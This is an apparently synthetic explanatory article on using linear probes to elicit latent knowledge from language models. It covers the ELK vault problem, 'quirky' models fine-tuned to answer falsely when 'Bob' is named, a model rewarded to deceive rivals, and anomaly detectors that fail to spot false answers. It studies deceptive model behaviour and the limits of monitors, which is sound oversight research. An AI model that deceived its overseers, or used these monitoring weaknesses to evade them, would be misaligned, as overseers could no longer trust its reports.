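# Linear probes with limited supervision as a way to elicit latent knowledge from language models

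## The problem of untrusted answers and the proposal to use probes

A language model is a neural network that takes in text and computes which words are likely to follow. Developers train it first on a large body of human writing and then, usually, on ratings that people or other programs give to its answers. Neither stage rewards truth itself. *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) points out that a model that imitates human writing can pick up common misconceptions, and that a model rewarded for answers that look right may make errors its raters cannot detect. It also argues that truth is a useful feature for many tasks, so training may well give the network some internal representation of it. If both points hold, a model can contain information about what is true and still output something else. Researchers call this information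 latent knowledge, and eliciting latent knowledge (ELK) is the task of extracting it.

One proposal for finding out what a language model knows when its answers can't be trusted is to use a linear probe, a simple classifier that takes the model's internal activations as input. People label statements they can verify as true or false, train the probe on those labels, and then use the probe's answer when they can't rely on the model's output.

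### The vault and the two reporters

*Eliciting latent knowledge* (Christiano, Cotra and Xu, 2021), a report from the Alignment Research Center, gives the standard statement of the problem. It describes a hypothetical AI system that guards a diamond in a vault full of sensors and machinery. The system's core is a predictor, a network that takes recent camera footage and a proposed sequence of actions and predicts what the camera will show next. A search procedure tries many action sequences and picks those whose predicted footage looks good to people. Many of the sequences are too complicated for anyone to follow, so people judge only the footage.

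Some action sequences produce footage that looks fine even though the diamond is gone. For example, a thief might take the diamond and tamper with the camera so that the picture doesn't change. The predictor still forecasts this picture correctly, which it could hardly do unless something in its computation corresponded to the tampering. The network therefore contains the information that people need and can't get from the footage.

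The obvious remedy is to ask the network directly. In their 2021 report, Christiano and his co-authors add a second output, the reporter, which shares the predictor's internal computation and answers questions such as whether the diamond is still in the room. People cannot label scenes they do not understand, so they train the reporter on easy ones, where a weak AI operates the vault and any tampering is obvious. Christiano and his co-authors grant that it is plausible, at first sight, that the reporter will also answer correctly in hard scenes.

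It then describes two reporters that this training could produce. The direct translator finds the part of the predictor's computation that corresponds to the diamond's location and puts it into words. The human simulator works out what a person would conclude from the predicted footage and outputs that. People always reach the right conclusion on the training scenes, so the two reporters give identical answers there and fit the training data equally well. Their answers differ when the tampering is too clever for people to notice. The Alignment Research Center's *ELK prize results* illustrates the difference with two worlds, one where the diamond is safe and one where it is gone and the camera has been hacked. The footage is the same in both, so the human simulator has to give the same answer.

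Mistakes in the labels make matters worse, because if a person mislabels even a few scenes in a systematic way, the human simulator reproduces the mistakes and fits the data better than the direct translator does. With perfect labels, the outcome depends on which of the two functions training finds more easily, and the 2021 report gives no way to guarantee that this is the direct translator. Penalising complicated reporters, for example, would eventually favour the human simulator as predictors grow. The penalty might favour the direct translator at first, since it needs only to locate a few concepts, while the human simulator needs a whole model of human reasoning. But the translation gets longer as the predictor becomes larger and its concepts stranger, while the model of human reasoning stays the same size.

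These arguments concern the worst case. In the report, Christiano and colleagues reject a training strategy as soon as they can describe one coherent situation in which it fails, however unlikely, but they accept that training on easy questions may work well enough in practice. Christiano put the chance that a worst-case solution exists at about 50%. *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* (Harris, Corra and colleagues, 2026) still introduces the problem through the direct translator and the human simulator.

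A linear probe is about the most restricted reporter one could build. It answers only whether a statement is true, and it is too simple to simulate a person's reasoning. This only partly addresses the worry about human simulators, because a network that predicts human writing must already model what people believe, and a probe could read off that belief instead of the truth. The 2021 report describes this problem for interpretability, the study of how networks compute their outputs, where someone looking for the neuron that represents the diamond might find the neuron that represents a human thinking there is a diamond.

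### From activations to a score

Burns and colleagues use the example question "Is 22+59=237?" The answer is no, because the sum is 81. Suppose a model reads the false statement "22 + 59 = 237".

The model splits the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and passes them through a stack of layers, a few dozen in a model of moderate size. At each layer, and for each token, it computes a vector of perhaps several thousand numbers. These vectors are the activations. To fit a probe, a researcher chooses one layer and one token, often the last, because by that point the model has processed the whole statement, and records the vector x found there. The probe then computes

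score = w·x + b = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w_d x_d + b

where d is the number of entries in the vector, w holds one weight for each entry, and b is a constant that sets the cut-off. A score above zero counts as "true". The weights w define a direction in the space of activations, and if true and false statements separate along it, researchers speak of a truth direction. The language model itself stays as it was; only w and b come from the labels.

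There are several ways to choose w. The difference-in-means probe subtracts the average activation of the false examples, μ₀, from the average activation of the true ones, μ₁, so w = μ₁ − μ₀. As an invented example, suppose activations have only two entries, with μ₁ = (3, 1) and μ₀ = (1, 2). Then w = (2, −1), and putting the cut-off halfway between the two averages gives b = −2.5. If the statement "22 + 59 = 81" has the activation (2.8, 0.9), its score is 5.6 − 0.9 − 2.5 = 2.2. If "22 + 59 = 237" has the activation (1.3, 1.8), its score is 2.6 − 1.8 − 2.5 = −1.7. A positive score means the probe classifies a statement as true, so it classifies both correctly.

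Logistic regression uses the same scoring formula but searches for the w and b that make the given labels as probable as possible, usually with a penalty that keeps the weights small. It turns each score s into a probability, p = 1/(1 + e^(−s)), so 2.2 would become 0.90 and −1.7 would become 0.15. This method can use any combination of entries that helps to separate the examples. Difference-in-means ignores such combinations, which makes it less accurate on the training distribution but may keep the probe from relying on patterns that hold only there.

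Many experiments use contrast pairs instead of single statements. The researcher takes the question "Is 22+59=237?" and appends "Yes" to one copy and "No" to the other, which gives two activation vectors. The copies differ only in the last word and in whether that answer is true. Burns and colleagues remove most of the effect of the last word by subtracting the average of all the "Yes" vectors from each "Yes" vector, and likewise for "No". For a labelled probe, they join the two vectors end to end and fit logistic regression, which doubles the number of weights. The method needs questions with two mutually exclusive answers fixed in advance, so it suits "Is this sum right?" better than "What is wrong with this plan?". Contrast pairs also make it possible to train unsupervised probes, which use no truth labels, by looking for a direction that gives a statement and its negation opposite scores.

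The usual measure of a probe's quality is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen true statement scores above a randomly chosen false one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect ranking gives 1; a value well below 0.5 means that the probe ranks the statements backwards. Suppose three true sums score 2.2, 0.9 and −0.4, and three false ones score 0.3, −0.8 and −1.7. The true sum scores higher in eight of the nine true-false pairs, so the AUROC is 8/9, or 0.89. But if the probe labels sums as true when they score above zero, it gets only four of the six right. Adding 5 to all six scores would leave the AUROC unchanged, but the probe would then label every sum as true. Because AUROC measures only ranking, an overseer who has to accept or reject a particular answer also needs a cut-off that holds in the new setting.

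The classifier is kept simple mainly because a powerful one could learn the task itself. The numerals 22, 59 and 237 are all present in the activations in some form, so a large enough network trained on them could learn to add, and would then score well even on a language model that had never added anything. Lee and Kondor (2026), in *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes*, require that a family of probes be simple and that it not depend on the arbitrary coordinates in which a model stores its information. They prove that only polynomials up to some fixed degree meet both requirements, with linear probes as the degree-one case. By their formula, a linear probe on vectors of 4,096 entries has 4,097 adjustable numbers, while an unrestricted quadratic probe has about 8.4 million, far more than a small set of labels can determine.

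Restricting probes to linear ones can reduce their performance. On a task that required comparing information across tokens, a compact quadratic probe beat linear probes by 16.8 to 20.0 percentage points of AUROC in Pythia models. So when a linear probe fails, the model may still contain the information in a form the probe can't detect.

### What it means for a model to know something it does not output

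Someone who concludes from a high AUROC that the model "knows" 237 is wrong could be making any of at least three claims, and the evidence for each differs.

The weakest claim is that the answer can be decoded from the activations, meaning that some probe can separate true sums from false ones on examples it was not trained on. This claim is only that the information is present, and it leaves open whether the model uses it.

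A stronger claim is that the model uses the information. To test this, a researcher can shift the activation for "22 + 59 = 237" along the direction w and check whether the model continues as though the sum were correct. Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) ran experiments of this sort in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models* and found that difference-in-means directions had far more causal influence on the output than directions from logistic regression. A probe can evidently decode the information well without matching what the model uses. However, a direction that strongly influences the output may encode what the model is about to output, and reading that would not help a researcher detect a false answer.

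Christiano and colleagues use a slightly different condition. One of their informal signs that a model knows a fact is that a feature of its computation reliably correlates with the fact, and that this correlation is responsible for the model's success at its training task. The vault's predictor meets this condition because it needs to represent the tampering to forecast the footage, even if its output never mentions tampering.

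The strongest claim is that the model believes the sum is wrong. This seems to require that the same information appears whoever the model is speaking for and however the question is worded. The information must also combine sensibly with other information, so that a later calculation that depends on the sum uses 81. A model that writes dialogue for a confused schoolboy may well represent that the boy thinks the answer is 237. The model uses that representation, but it is not the model's own belief about arithmetic. The 2021 report gives no formal definition here. It relies on human judgement and considers only plain questions about the world, such as whether the diamond is in the room, with the expectation that there will be little dispute about what the model knew.

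An overseer does not need to know whether language models have beliefs, because a probe that separates true from false answers in the cases that matter is useful either way. Whether the model uses the feature that the probe detects is harder to set aside, because the probe's accuracy is measured on labelled examples and the overseer cares about unlabelled ones. If the model depends on the feature to do its work, that is some reason, though far from a guarantee, to expect the feature to persist in new settings. Mallen and colleagues cite earlier work in statistics which argues that variables with a causal role hold up better when the setting changes.

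### Three kinds of limited supervision

The labels for the probe have to come from people, and "limited" supervision can mean three different shortages.

Labels may be few because expert time is expensive, and careful checking adds to the cost. Given only 50 examples and vectors of 4,096 entries, a linear probe can almost always fit any labelling perfectly, including a random one, so a perfect score on the training examples is no evidence that the probe works. But people can check a small set thoroughly. Christiano and colleagues note that if 10,000 examples suffice to train an honest reporter, the procedure can tolerate any error rate well below one in 10,000.

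An overseer may have labels only for easy questions. For example, she might have thousands of labels for sums with small numbers but want to apply the probe to sums too long for her to check. More labels for easy questions would not close this gap. Mallen and colleagues recreate it in their addition data. They measure difficulty by the smaller of the two numbers, and call the lowest quarter of examples easy and the highest quarter hard. A probe shows easy-to-hard generalisation if it is trained on the easy examples and still works on the hard ones.

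In other cases, labels may come only from contexts where people can check the model's output and find it true. The correct answer and the model's answer are then always the same, so, as Mallen and colleagues note, training could equally well produce a probe that detects the correct answer or one that detects what the model will output. If the model answers sums correctly for one user and wrongly for another, and all the labels come from conversations with the first, both kinds of probe will do well on the first user's conversations. Only testing them on the second user's conversations will reveal the difference. A probe that still tracks the truth there shows truthful-to-untruthful generalisation.

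Success under one shortage is little evidence of success under another. Fitting a probe to 50 sums of every length tests whether a few labels are enough, but doesn't test whether the probe works on harder sums than it was trained on or when the model's outputs are false. Fitting a probe to 100,000 short sums and testing it on long ones may show that it generalises from easy to hard, but doesn't test false outputs if the model answers honestly throughout. The overseer of a capable and untrusted model is likely to face all three shortages together.

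### The proposal as an argument

Put together, the case for relying on such probes runs as follows.

1. The model's activations encode the correct answer along a linear direction, even when its output is false.
2. The labels that people can supply are sufficient to find that direction.
3. The resulting probe works on questions harder than those it was trained on.
4. It works in cases where the model's output is false.
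5. Success on questions with known answers is good evidence of success on questions whose answers nobody can check.

Conclusion: overseers can use the probe's score as evidence about answers they cannot verify.

Premise 1 could be false because the language model lacks the answer or because it holds the answer in a form that no linear probe can read. Burns and colleagues gave early evidence for the premise. They put wrongly answered questions before the real one, which lowered the accuracy of one model's outputs (UnifiedQA) from 80.4% to 70.9% but did not lower the accuracy of an unsupervised probe on the same model. The wrong answers had little effect on most of their other models, so the result shows that a probe can recover answers that a model's outputs get wrong, but not how often this happens.

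Premise 2 can fail without any visible sign. Suppose the activations encode both the truth and another feature, such as what most people believe, and the two agree on every trusted label. Both directions then fit the labels equally well, and a probe may learn either one or a mixture. This is the human simulator problem again, since a linear probe for what people believe is no more complex than one for the truth.

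Under premises 3 and 4, the probe still works after each of two changes of setting. An overseer needs it to work when both changes occur at once, since the answers she most wants to check are false answers to hard questions. A probe that handles each change separately might fail when they are combined. Mallen and colleagues therefore test the combination on models they trained to err whenever a certain name appears in the prompt. They report that their best probe recovered 75% of the gap in AUROC between untruthful and truthful contexts.

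Premise 5 concerns the tests. As Mallen and colleagues acknowledge, no experiment can score a probe on questions that nobody can answer, so researchers use questions with known answers and withhold some of the labels. The "hard" questions in these tests are meant to be hard for an imagined overseer, but the experimenter already knows the answers. Whether the results apply to questions people really cannot answer depends on how similar the two kinds of questions are, which the experimenter cannot check directly.

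Mallen and colleagues observe that a method of this kind can be useful even if it is no more accurate than the model's output or a human reviewer, as long as it errs on different questions. A probe that is wrong one time in five can still alert a reviewer to a false answer she would have accepted. But if it is wrong about the same answers that fool the reviewer, it adds nothing, and its agreement may make her more confident than she should be.

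## The experiment with models trained to give false answers

To test this argument, an experimenter needs a model that can work out the right answer but outputs a wrong one, on questions whose answers the experimenter already knows. Mallen and colleagues made such models, which they called "quirky" models, by fine-tuning small language models (training existing models further on new examples). Each one learned to answer correctly when the prompt contained the name "Alice" and to make a systematic error when it contained the name "Bob".

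This is early work, published in 2023 and revised in 2024, on models far smaller than the leading ones of 2026. It is still the most direct test of the proposal, because it tests premises 3 and 4 separately and together. The first version used only maths questions, while the revised one uses 12 datasets. Five cover kinds of arithmetic, and the others cover capital cities, the hemispheres and populations of cities, authorship, science, the sentiment of a text, and whether one sentence follows from another (natural language inference). Mallen and colleagues fine-tuned 8 base models on each dataset separately, which gave 96 quirky models.

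### One sum with two labels

Each item asks the model for a yes-or-no judgement, and each has two labels, one for each character. Suppose Bob's error in addition is to add one to the first digit of the correct sum. Since 22 + 59 is 81, Bob's answer would be 91, and three possible items would have these labels:

| Statement | Label for Alice | Label for Bob |
|---|---|---|
| 22 + 59 = 81 | true | false |
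| 22 + 59 = 91 | false | true |
| 22 + 59 = 237 | false | false |

Fine-tuning teaches the model to output the label that belongs to the character in the prompt. Alice's label is always correct, so in her prompts the model's output matches the truth except when the model makes a mistake. In Bob's prompts, the output differs from the truth on the first two statements but not on the third, so only the first two can distinguish a probe that tracks the truth from one that tracks the model's upcoming output. The truth-tracking probe will score 81 above 91 whoever is named, while the output-tracking probe will score 91 above 81 when the prompt names Bob.

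Training the model to answer correctly in Alice's prompts lets the experimenters measure how well it can solve the problem. If they had trained it only on Bob's answers, it might have lost the ability to produce correct ones, and they couldn't have told whether a failed probe had missed the knowledge or the model had none. Using both kinds of prompt also simulates the situation of an overseer who can trust the model's output in some contexts but not in others.

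The experiment used low-rank adaptation (LoRA) for fine-tuning, which leaves the original weights fixed and trains a small set of additional ones. This may make the probe more likely to succeed, because a small addition can redirect the output when Bob is named while leaving intact the network's existing way of working out the answer. Full fine-tuning can alter every weight, so it has more scope to disturb that computation. The layout of the prompt could matter for a similar reason. If the name comes first, the model could in principle apply Bob's rule without ever computing the true answer, whereas if the name comes after the sum, the model has to process the sum before it can tell whose answer to give.

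### Training on Alice and testing on Bob

Mallen and colleagues fitted linear probes to activations from Alice's prompts and tested them on three kinds of transfer. For the Alice-to-Bob transfer, they trained the probe on Alice's prompts at every difficulty and tested whether it gave the correct answers on Bob's, which measures truthful-to-untruthful generalisation. The easy-to-hard transfer changes only the difficulty, from the easiest quarter of the questions to the hardest quarter. The third transfer, from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones, makes both changes.

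Supervision was limited to easy questions and truthful contexts, but each probe could train on up to 4,000 labelled examples. The experiment therefore doesn't show whether 50 labels would be enough.

The results use a measure called performance gap recovered. It compares the probe with the model's own output in the two kinds of context:

performance gap recovered = (AUROC of the probe − floor) / (ceiling − floor)

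The gap is the difference between the AUROC of the model's output in Alice's prompts and in Bob's prompts, both scored against the truth. A probe recovers 0% of the gap if its AUROC in Bob's prompts only matches that of the model's output there, and 100% if it matches that of the model's output in Alice's prompts.

For the hard questions, the floor was 0.53 and the ceiling 0.87 on average. The floor is well above zero because Bob's rule gives the right label for some items, such as 22 + 59 = 237 in the table above. The ceiling is below 1 because even in Alice's prompts the model gets some hard questions wrong, and a probe can hardly be blamed for missing answers that the model doesn't have. The best probe was logistic regression on contrast pairs, and it recovered 75% of the gap when it went from Alice's easy questions to Bob's hard ones. Its AUROC was therefore about

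0.53 + 0.75 × (0.87 − 0.53) = 0.53 + 0.255 ≈ 0.79.

In the Alice-to-Bob transfer, where the training questions were as hard as the test questions, the same method recovered 89% of the gap.

These figures are good evidence that a probe trained only where the output is true can still work where it is false. A probe that had only learned to predict the output would have scored close to the minimum. Mallen and colleagues also sensibly used probes with random weights as a baseline. On some data, true and false statements differ along so many directions that even an arbitrary one partly separates them, so we can credit the training labels only if a trained probe does better than the random ones.

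### How much the results vary

Paulo, Marshall and Belrose (2024), in *Does Transformer Interpretability Transfer to RNNs?*, repeated the experiment on two more models of about three billion parameters. One, BTLM-3B, is a transformer, the architecture of nearly all current language models. The other, Mamba 2.8B, is a recurrent network, which reads text in sequence and carries a compressed state forward. The paper reports results for individual datasets, which show variation that an average over 12 datasets can hide. It omits the population dataset because all its easy examples are labelled "true", which leaves a probe with no false examples to compare with the true ones.

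The table gives AUROCs for Mamba on hard questions, with a difference-in-means probe trained on Alice's easy questions. The last column contains the results of applying the formula above to the published values.

| Dataset | Output for Bob (floor) | Output for Alice (ceiling) | Probe on Bob's prompts | Gap recovered |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sentiment | 0.86 | 0.98 | 0.98 | 100% |
| Authorship | 0.21 | 0.87 | 0.82 | 92% |
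| Addition | 0.31 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 84% |
| Hemispheres | 0.65 | 0.96 | 0.90 | 81% |
| Subtraction | 0.21 | 0.91 | 0.68 | 67% |
| Science | 0.89 | 0.99 | 0.91 | 20% |
| Squaring | 0.54 | 0.77 | 0.52 | −9% |
| Multiplication | 0.49 | 0.63 | 0.87 | 271% |
| Capitals | 0.91 | 0.91 | 0.84 | undefined |
| Language inference | 0.86 | 0.86 | 0.87 | undefined |
| Modular addition | 0.59 | 0.59 | 0.49 | undefined |

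The percentages are hard to interpret for several of these datasets. When the output is about as accurate for Bob as for Alice, the formula divides by a number close to zero, which makes the values meaningless for two of the 12 datasets in the original study. In the replication, the output is just as accurate for Bob as for Alice on capitals and language inference, so a probe has almost no lost accuracy to recover. The undefined value for modular addition probably means the model never learned the task, since its output is barely better than guessing for either character. The science result is only 20%, even though the probe's AUROC is 0.91, because the floor is already 0.89.

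Multiplication is also odd because the probe does much better than the model's output even for Alice. Either the activations contain more information about the product than the output uses, or the probe picks up some other property that distinguishes false products. The AUROC alone isn't enough to tell which.

Authorship, addition and subtraction are more informative. On all three, the output for Bob is worse than guessing, so a probe that followed it would also tend to rank false statements above true ones, but the probes score between 0.68 and 0.82. Squaring is a clear failure, because the output for Alice reaches 0.77, which shows that the model has some ability the probe doesn't recover.

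Averaged over the 11 datasets, the difference-in-means probe scores 0.78 on Mamba and about 0.75 on BTLM. By the same formula, applied to these averages, it recovers roughly 76% and 70% of the gap, close to the original 75%. Logistic regression on contrast pairs, the best method in the revised study, recovers only about 67% on Mamba and 51% on BTLM. (For BTLM, the summary table of Paulo and colleagues gives this method an AUROC of 0.52, but their results for the individual datasets average 0.71, so the lower number is evidently an error.) In the first, maths-only version of their study, Mallen and colleagues had also found that difference-in-means generalised best. Overall performance seems fairly stable across these small models, but the ranking of the methods isn't, so an overseer could not safely choose a probing method by its published ranking.

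### Probes trained without labels

The same experiments tested two unsupervised probes from the work of Burns and colleagues. Contrast-consistent search (CCS) looks for opposite scores on a statement and its negation. Contrastive representation clustering (CRC) looks for the direction along which the differences within contrast pairs vary most.

In the replication by Paulo and colleagues, CCS and CRC both did reasonably well when trained only on Alice's easy examples. On Bob's hard questions, CCS averaged 0.71 for Mamba and 0.70 for BTLM, and CRC averaged 0.71 and 0.68. Logistic regression with labels reached 0.76 and 0.69. When the unsupervised probes were trained on examples from all the contexts together, CCS fell to 0.54 on both models, little better than guessing. CRC fell much less, to 0.69 and 0.66.

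A likely reason for the drop in CCS's performance is that Bob's answer, like the truth, flips between a statement and its negation. In Alice's prompts the correct answer and the model's own answer nearly always agree, so a method based on consistency is likely to find a direction that tracks both. Once Bob's prompts are included, the two answers diverge, and nothing in the method makes it more likely to find a direction that tracks the truth. The better CCS results therefore depend on someone first selecting contexts in which the model answers truthfully, which is itself a form of supervision.

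Results also differed widely between tasks, which the averages don't show. On sentiment with Mamba, CCS scored 0.98 and logistic regression 0.97, but on hemispheres, CCS scored 0.48 and logistic regression 0.90. Labels helped mainly on tasks where the two classes weren't already far apart.

### The choice of layer

A model with a few dozen layers gives a researcher a few dozen probes to choose from. Picking the one that does best on Bob's prompts would require labels that an overseer lacks. Mallen and colleagues avoid using those labels with a rule they call the earliest informative layer. They test each layer's probe on examples like those it was trained on, and choose the first layer whose result is close to the best.

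An early layer can be preferable to the best-performing one because activations in the last layers mainly have to determine the next word, so the model's upcoming answer is likely to be prominent there. A late-layer probe can then fit the labels on Alice's prompts perfectly by reading that answer. In the middle layers, the model may have computed whether 22 + 59 = 91 is correct but not yet turned this into Bob's reply. Mallen and colleagues found that middle-layer probes usually track the truth whatever the model outputs, while late-layer probes sometimes track the output instead.

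Jayabahu (2026), in *The Truth Was Never Gone*, found an extreme version of this pattern with a similar design. The prompt states a secret bit, for instance that an access flag is set to 1, and the user introduces himself as an ally or a rival. Jayabahu rewarded Gemma-2-9B for telling allies the true value and rivals the opposite, until it answered falsely in every rival trial he evaluated. A truth probe trained only on ally trials then had an AUROC of 0.006 on rival trials at the final layer, so it ranked almost every pair of true and false examples backwards. The same kind of probe reached 1.000 at earlier layers of the same model. An overseer who chose the final layer would have had a probe that almost perfectly detected something other than the truth, and the trials she could check would not have revealed the problem.

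The choice of layer matters a great deal, and the evidence favours an early or middle one, though only as a rule of thumb. In Jayabahu's experiments, the depth at which the probe starts to invert differs between model families, and in one Llama model the score was 0.000 at layers 18 to 21 and then rose to 0.056 by layer 32. The bit that his probes look for is also written in the prompt, so an early-layer probe may only be recovering a copy of the input, which is easier than recovering an answer that the model had to compute.

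The wording of the prompt can affect a probe's score as much as the layer does. Jayabahu tested Llama-3.1-8B, without further training, on 14 variants of the instruction to deceive rivals and fitted a new probe on the ally trials of each. The AUROCs on rival trials ranged from 0.080 to 1.000. For the variant with the lowest score, a probe fitted under a different reference prompt scored 0.986 on the same rival trials. Both probes classified every held-out ally trial correctly, so their results in the trustworthy contexts could not have been used to predict which one would fail.

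### Detecting that Bob is in the prompt

Mallen and colleagues also tried a less ambitious tool, which they call mechanistic anomaly detection. An overseer might check only whether the model is working in its usual way, rather than which answer is correct, and look more closely when it isn't. Their detector reached an AUROC of 0.95.

The detector uses the probes' scores from all layers at once. For each example it lists these scores in a vector x. It then computes the mean μ and the covariance matrix Σ of such vectors over Alice's easy examples, and measures how far a new example lies from them by the Mahalanobis distance:

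d(x) = √((x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ))

This distance takes account of how the scores normally vary together. Suppose there were only two layers, whose scores both averaged 0 with a standard deviation of 2 and had a correlation of 0.9. An example with scores of 2 and 2 would have a distance of about 1.0, while one with scores of 2 and −2 would have a distance of about 4.5. Neither score in the second example is unusual alone, but the two layers' scores are normally close together. In principle, the detector could therefore flag cases where a middle layer represents a statement as true while a late layer encodes the upcoming answer that it is false.

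The 0.95 is the detector's AUROC for separating Bob's hard examples from Alice's hard examples, which is a narrower task than detecting falsehoods. Bob's rule gives the right label for some statements, and flagging those also raises the detector's score. The simplest way to get a high score would be to check whether the name in the prompt is Alice.

Johnston, Chakraborty and Belrose (2025), in *Mechanistic Anomaly Detection for "Quirky" Language Models*, examined this weakness. They replaced the two names with 16 that call for correct answers and 16 that call for faulty ones. They trained the detector on easy questions with four of the "Alice-like" names and tested it on hard questions with twelve other names of each kind, so it could no longer succeed only by recognising a familiar name. On Mistral 7B, anomaly detection from activations became easier only on modular addition, and it became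 much harder on many of the other datasets. The average AUROC, with Mahalanobis distance applied directly to the activations, was 0.82 for Mistral and 0.74 for Llama 3.1 8B.

They also split the test examples by whether the two kinds of character would give the same answer. If the detectors worked by picking up a conflict between the truth and the coming output, they should do better where the answers differ, but they did slightly worse. The average fell from 0.83 where the answers agreed to 0.79 where they differed for Mistral, and from 0.75 to 0.71 for Llama. So these detectors seem to respond mainly to the kind of character in the prompt, or to the way the model handles that character, and hardly at all to whether the answer is false. They are still useful if untruthful contexts are rare and an overseer can inspect all of them, but she can't use them to decide which answers to reject.

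Detection also depended heavily on the task. On the arithmetic datasets, the best detectors usually had AUROCs at or close to 1.000 for both models. On Llama's non-arithmetic datasets, no average AUROC was above 0.53. Llama had failed to learn to behave differently for the two kinds of name on some of these datasets, which explains part of the difference, but the detectors also did poorly on sentiment and population, where it had learned to do so. EleutherAI's *mad research update 2*, from the research group where Belrose works, attributes much of the variation to the distance between the average activations in the two kinds of context, which was smaller in Llama. In EleutherAI's *mechanistic anomaly detection research update*, methods based on how internal components affect the output did not consistently outperform simpler ones that used only activations.

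The detector and the probe tend to fail on different tasks. In the replication by Paulo and colleagues, the difference-in-means probe on BTLM scored 0.87 on capitals and 0.55 on modular addition, while the corresponding detector, which used the original two names, scored 0.56 on capitals and 1.00 on modular addition. A model can process Bob's prompts in a clearly different way even when no linear probe can recover the right answer from them.

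Others have used the quirky models as a benchmark for new probing methods, but results reported under that name may not be comparable. *MechELK* (2026), a framework that relies on features extracted by a second network, lists a "Quirky LM" dataset of 1,200 factual questions. That doesn't match the 12 datasets of the original, and *MechELK* also credits CCS to the wrong paper, so its scores shouldn't be compared with those above.

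### Whether the fine-tuning made the truth easier to find

The most serious doubt about the 75% figure is that fine-tuning may have strengthened the direction the probe finds. Each model was rewarded for outputting correct labels in Alice's prompts. This makes the experiment interpretable, but it may have done more than preserve knowledge the model already had. To lower its error on thousands of labelled statements, a network has to produce a clear internal signal for "this statement is true", and a signal that feeds a yes-or-no output is likely to be close to linear.

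The course of training fits this suspicion, since Johnston and colleagues observed that models often learned to answer the questions correctly before they learned to treat the two kinds of name differently. Bob's false answers may therefore be a late adjustment to a network that already computes the right label, and the training setup would then more or less guarantee that this label remains in the activations. A model that had picked up a misconception from its training text might never have computed the correct answer, so falsehoods that nobody deliberately trained into a model could be harder to catch.

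A further experiment by Jayabahu suggests what can happen without such training. He used a version of his game in which the model has to infer the secret bit because the prompt no longer states it. For example, one prompt gives queue P 74 items and queue Q 21, and sets the bit to 1 if P holds fewer items than Q, so the bit is 0. He instructed Gemma-2-9B to deceive rivals but didn't fine-tune it on the game. A probe trained on labelled examples from both ally and rival trials was at chance up to layer 16 and then rose to 1.000, so the model did represent the bit. In a repeat of the experiment, a probe trained on ally trials alone never scored above 0.551 on rival trials at any layer he sampled, so no rule for choosing among those layers would have made it work.

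An overseer has no labels from the untruthful contexts, so she is in the same position as the second probe. Jayabahu's result is therefore a warning about premise 2 as well as premise 4, because the information was present and linear, but a probe trained on the available labels still didn't find it. It is harder to judge how much weight this result should carry against the results from 96 quirky models. It concerns a single artificial task, which the model did badly, giving false answers in only 54.5% of rival trials and correct ones in 73.3% of ally trials. The quirky models had been trained on their task and mostly did it well for Alice. That training may have made the truth easy to find, but the two experiments also differ in the model, the task and the way they induced false answers, so comparing them can't isolate the effect of training.

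Fine-tuning on hard questions adds to the problem. Johnston and colleagues trained their models on questions of every difficulty and restricted only the detectors to easy ones. The models therefore received correct labels for hard questions that the imagined overseer couldn't answer. Nobody could supply such labels for questions that people really can't answer. A closer imitation of the overseer's problem would fine-tune the model only on Alice's answers to easy questions, leave it to generalize to hard ones, and then test whether the probe still recovers the truth when Bob is in the prompt.

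## How few labelled examples a probe needs

Mallen and colleagues gave each of their probes up to 4,000 labelled examples. An overseer who relies on careful expert checking for labels might have only 20. Premise 2, that the labels people can supply are enough to find the truth direction, depends partly on how many labels a probe needs.

### Why a handful of labels can be enough

Whether twenty labels are enough to train a linear probe with 4,097 parameters depends mostly on the noise, meaning everything that makes the activations of two true statements differ, such as topic and wording. The following example uses invented numbers.

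Suppose the average activation of true statements lies D = 4 away from the average activation of false ones, in units where the noise has a standard deviation of 1 in each dimension it occupies. With unlimited labels, a difference-in-means probe would point exactly along the line between the two averages and have an AUROC of 0.998. With only n examples per class, each estimated average has a random error with a variance of 1/n in every noisy dimension. The probe subtracts one average from the other, so the variances add up to 2/n per dimension, and over k noisy dimensions the squared error comes to about 2k/n. The true difference contributes D² to the squared length of w and the error contributes 2k/n, which gives

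squared cosine of the angle between w and the true direction = D² / (D² + 2k/n)

A squared cosine of 1 means the probe points in the correct direction, and 0 means it is perpendicular to that direction. The distance between the classes along w shrinks from D to D × cosine. If the noise is normally distributed, the AUROC is Φ(D × cosine / √2), where Φ(z) is the share of a standard normal distribution below z.

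With 10 examples per class and noise in all 4,096 dimensions, the squared cosine is 16 / (16 + 819) = 0.019. The cosine is then 0.14 and the expected AUROC about 0.65. If the noise occupies only 50 dimensions, the squared cosine is 16 / (16 + 10) = 0.62, the cosine is 0.78 and the AUROC about 0.99. The same formula gives approximate AUROCs for other numbers of labels:

| Examples per class | Noise in 4,096 dimensions | Noise in 50 dimensions |
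|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.55 | 0.85 |
| 10 | 0.65 | 0.99 |
| 100 | 0.87 | 1.00 |
| 1,000 | 0.99 | 1.00 |

The number of labelled examples a probe needs therefore depends less on the length of the vector than on the number of directions in which activations vary appreciably. This variation is uneven in real models, so they probably fall between the two columns. Contrast pairs should also help, because subtracting one vector from the other removes much of the variation from topic and wording.

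### Experiments with very small label sets

An overseer who has checked thousands of a model's answers and found only three false ones has many examples of true answers but almost none of false ones. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2025) studied this situation in a workshop paper, *Training Reliable Activation Probes With a Handful of Positive Examples*, using two tasks. Probes on Gemma-2-9B had to identify spam emails, and probes on Llama-3.3-70B had to identify dishonest replies in MASK, a benchmark that uses neutral questions to establish what a model believes and then pressures it to say something else. Tyagi and Heimersheim kept only cases where the model knew the right answer, so a probe couldn't fail just because the model lacked that knowledge.

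With 1 to 10 positive examples (spam or dishonest replies), training on a large stock of negative examples (1,750 for spam and 340 for honesty) gave a higher AUROC than training on equal numbers of each class, by 0.045 on spam and 0.055 on honesty. With 50 to 150 positive examples, the gains were 0.000 on spam and 0.007 on honesty.

This may be because 2/n in the formula above becomes 1/n₊ + 1/n₋ when the classes have different sizes. A very large number of negatives therefore removes almost half of the error, about as much as doubling the positives would. In the 50-dimensional illustration, 1,750 negatives raise the AUROC from about 0.85 to 0.92 if there is one positive example. With ten positives, there is little error left to remove, so the AUROC rises only from 0.987 to 0.993.

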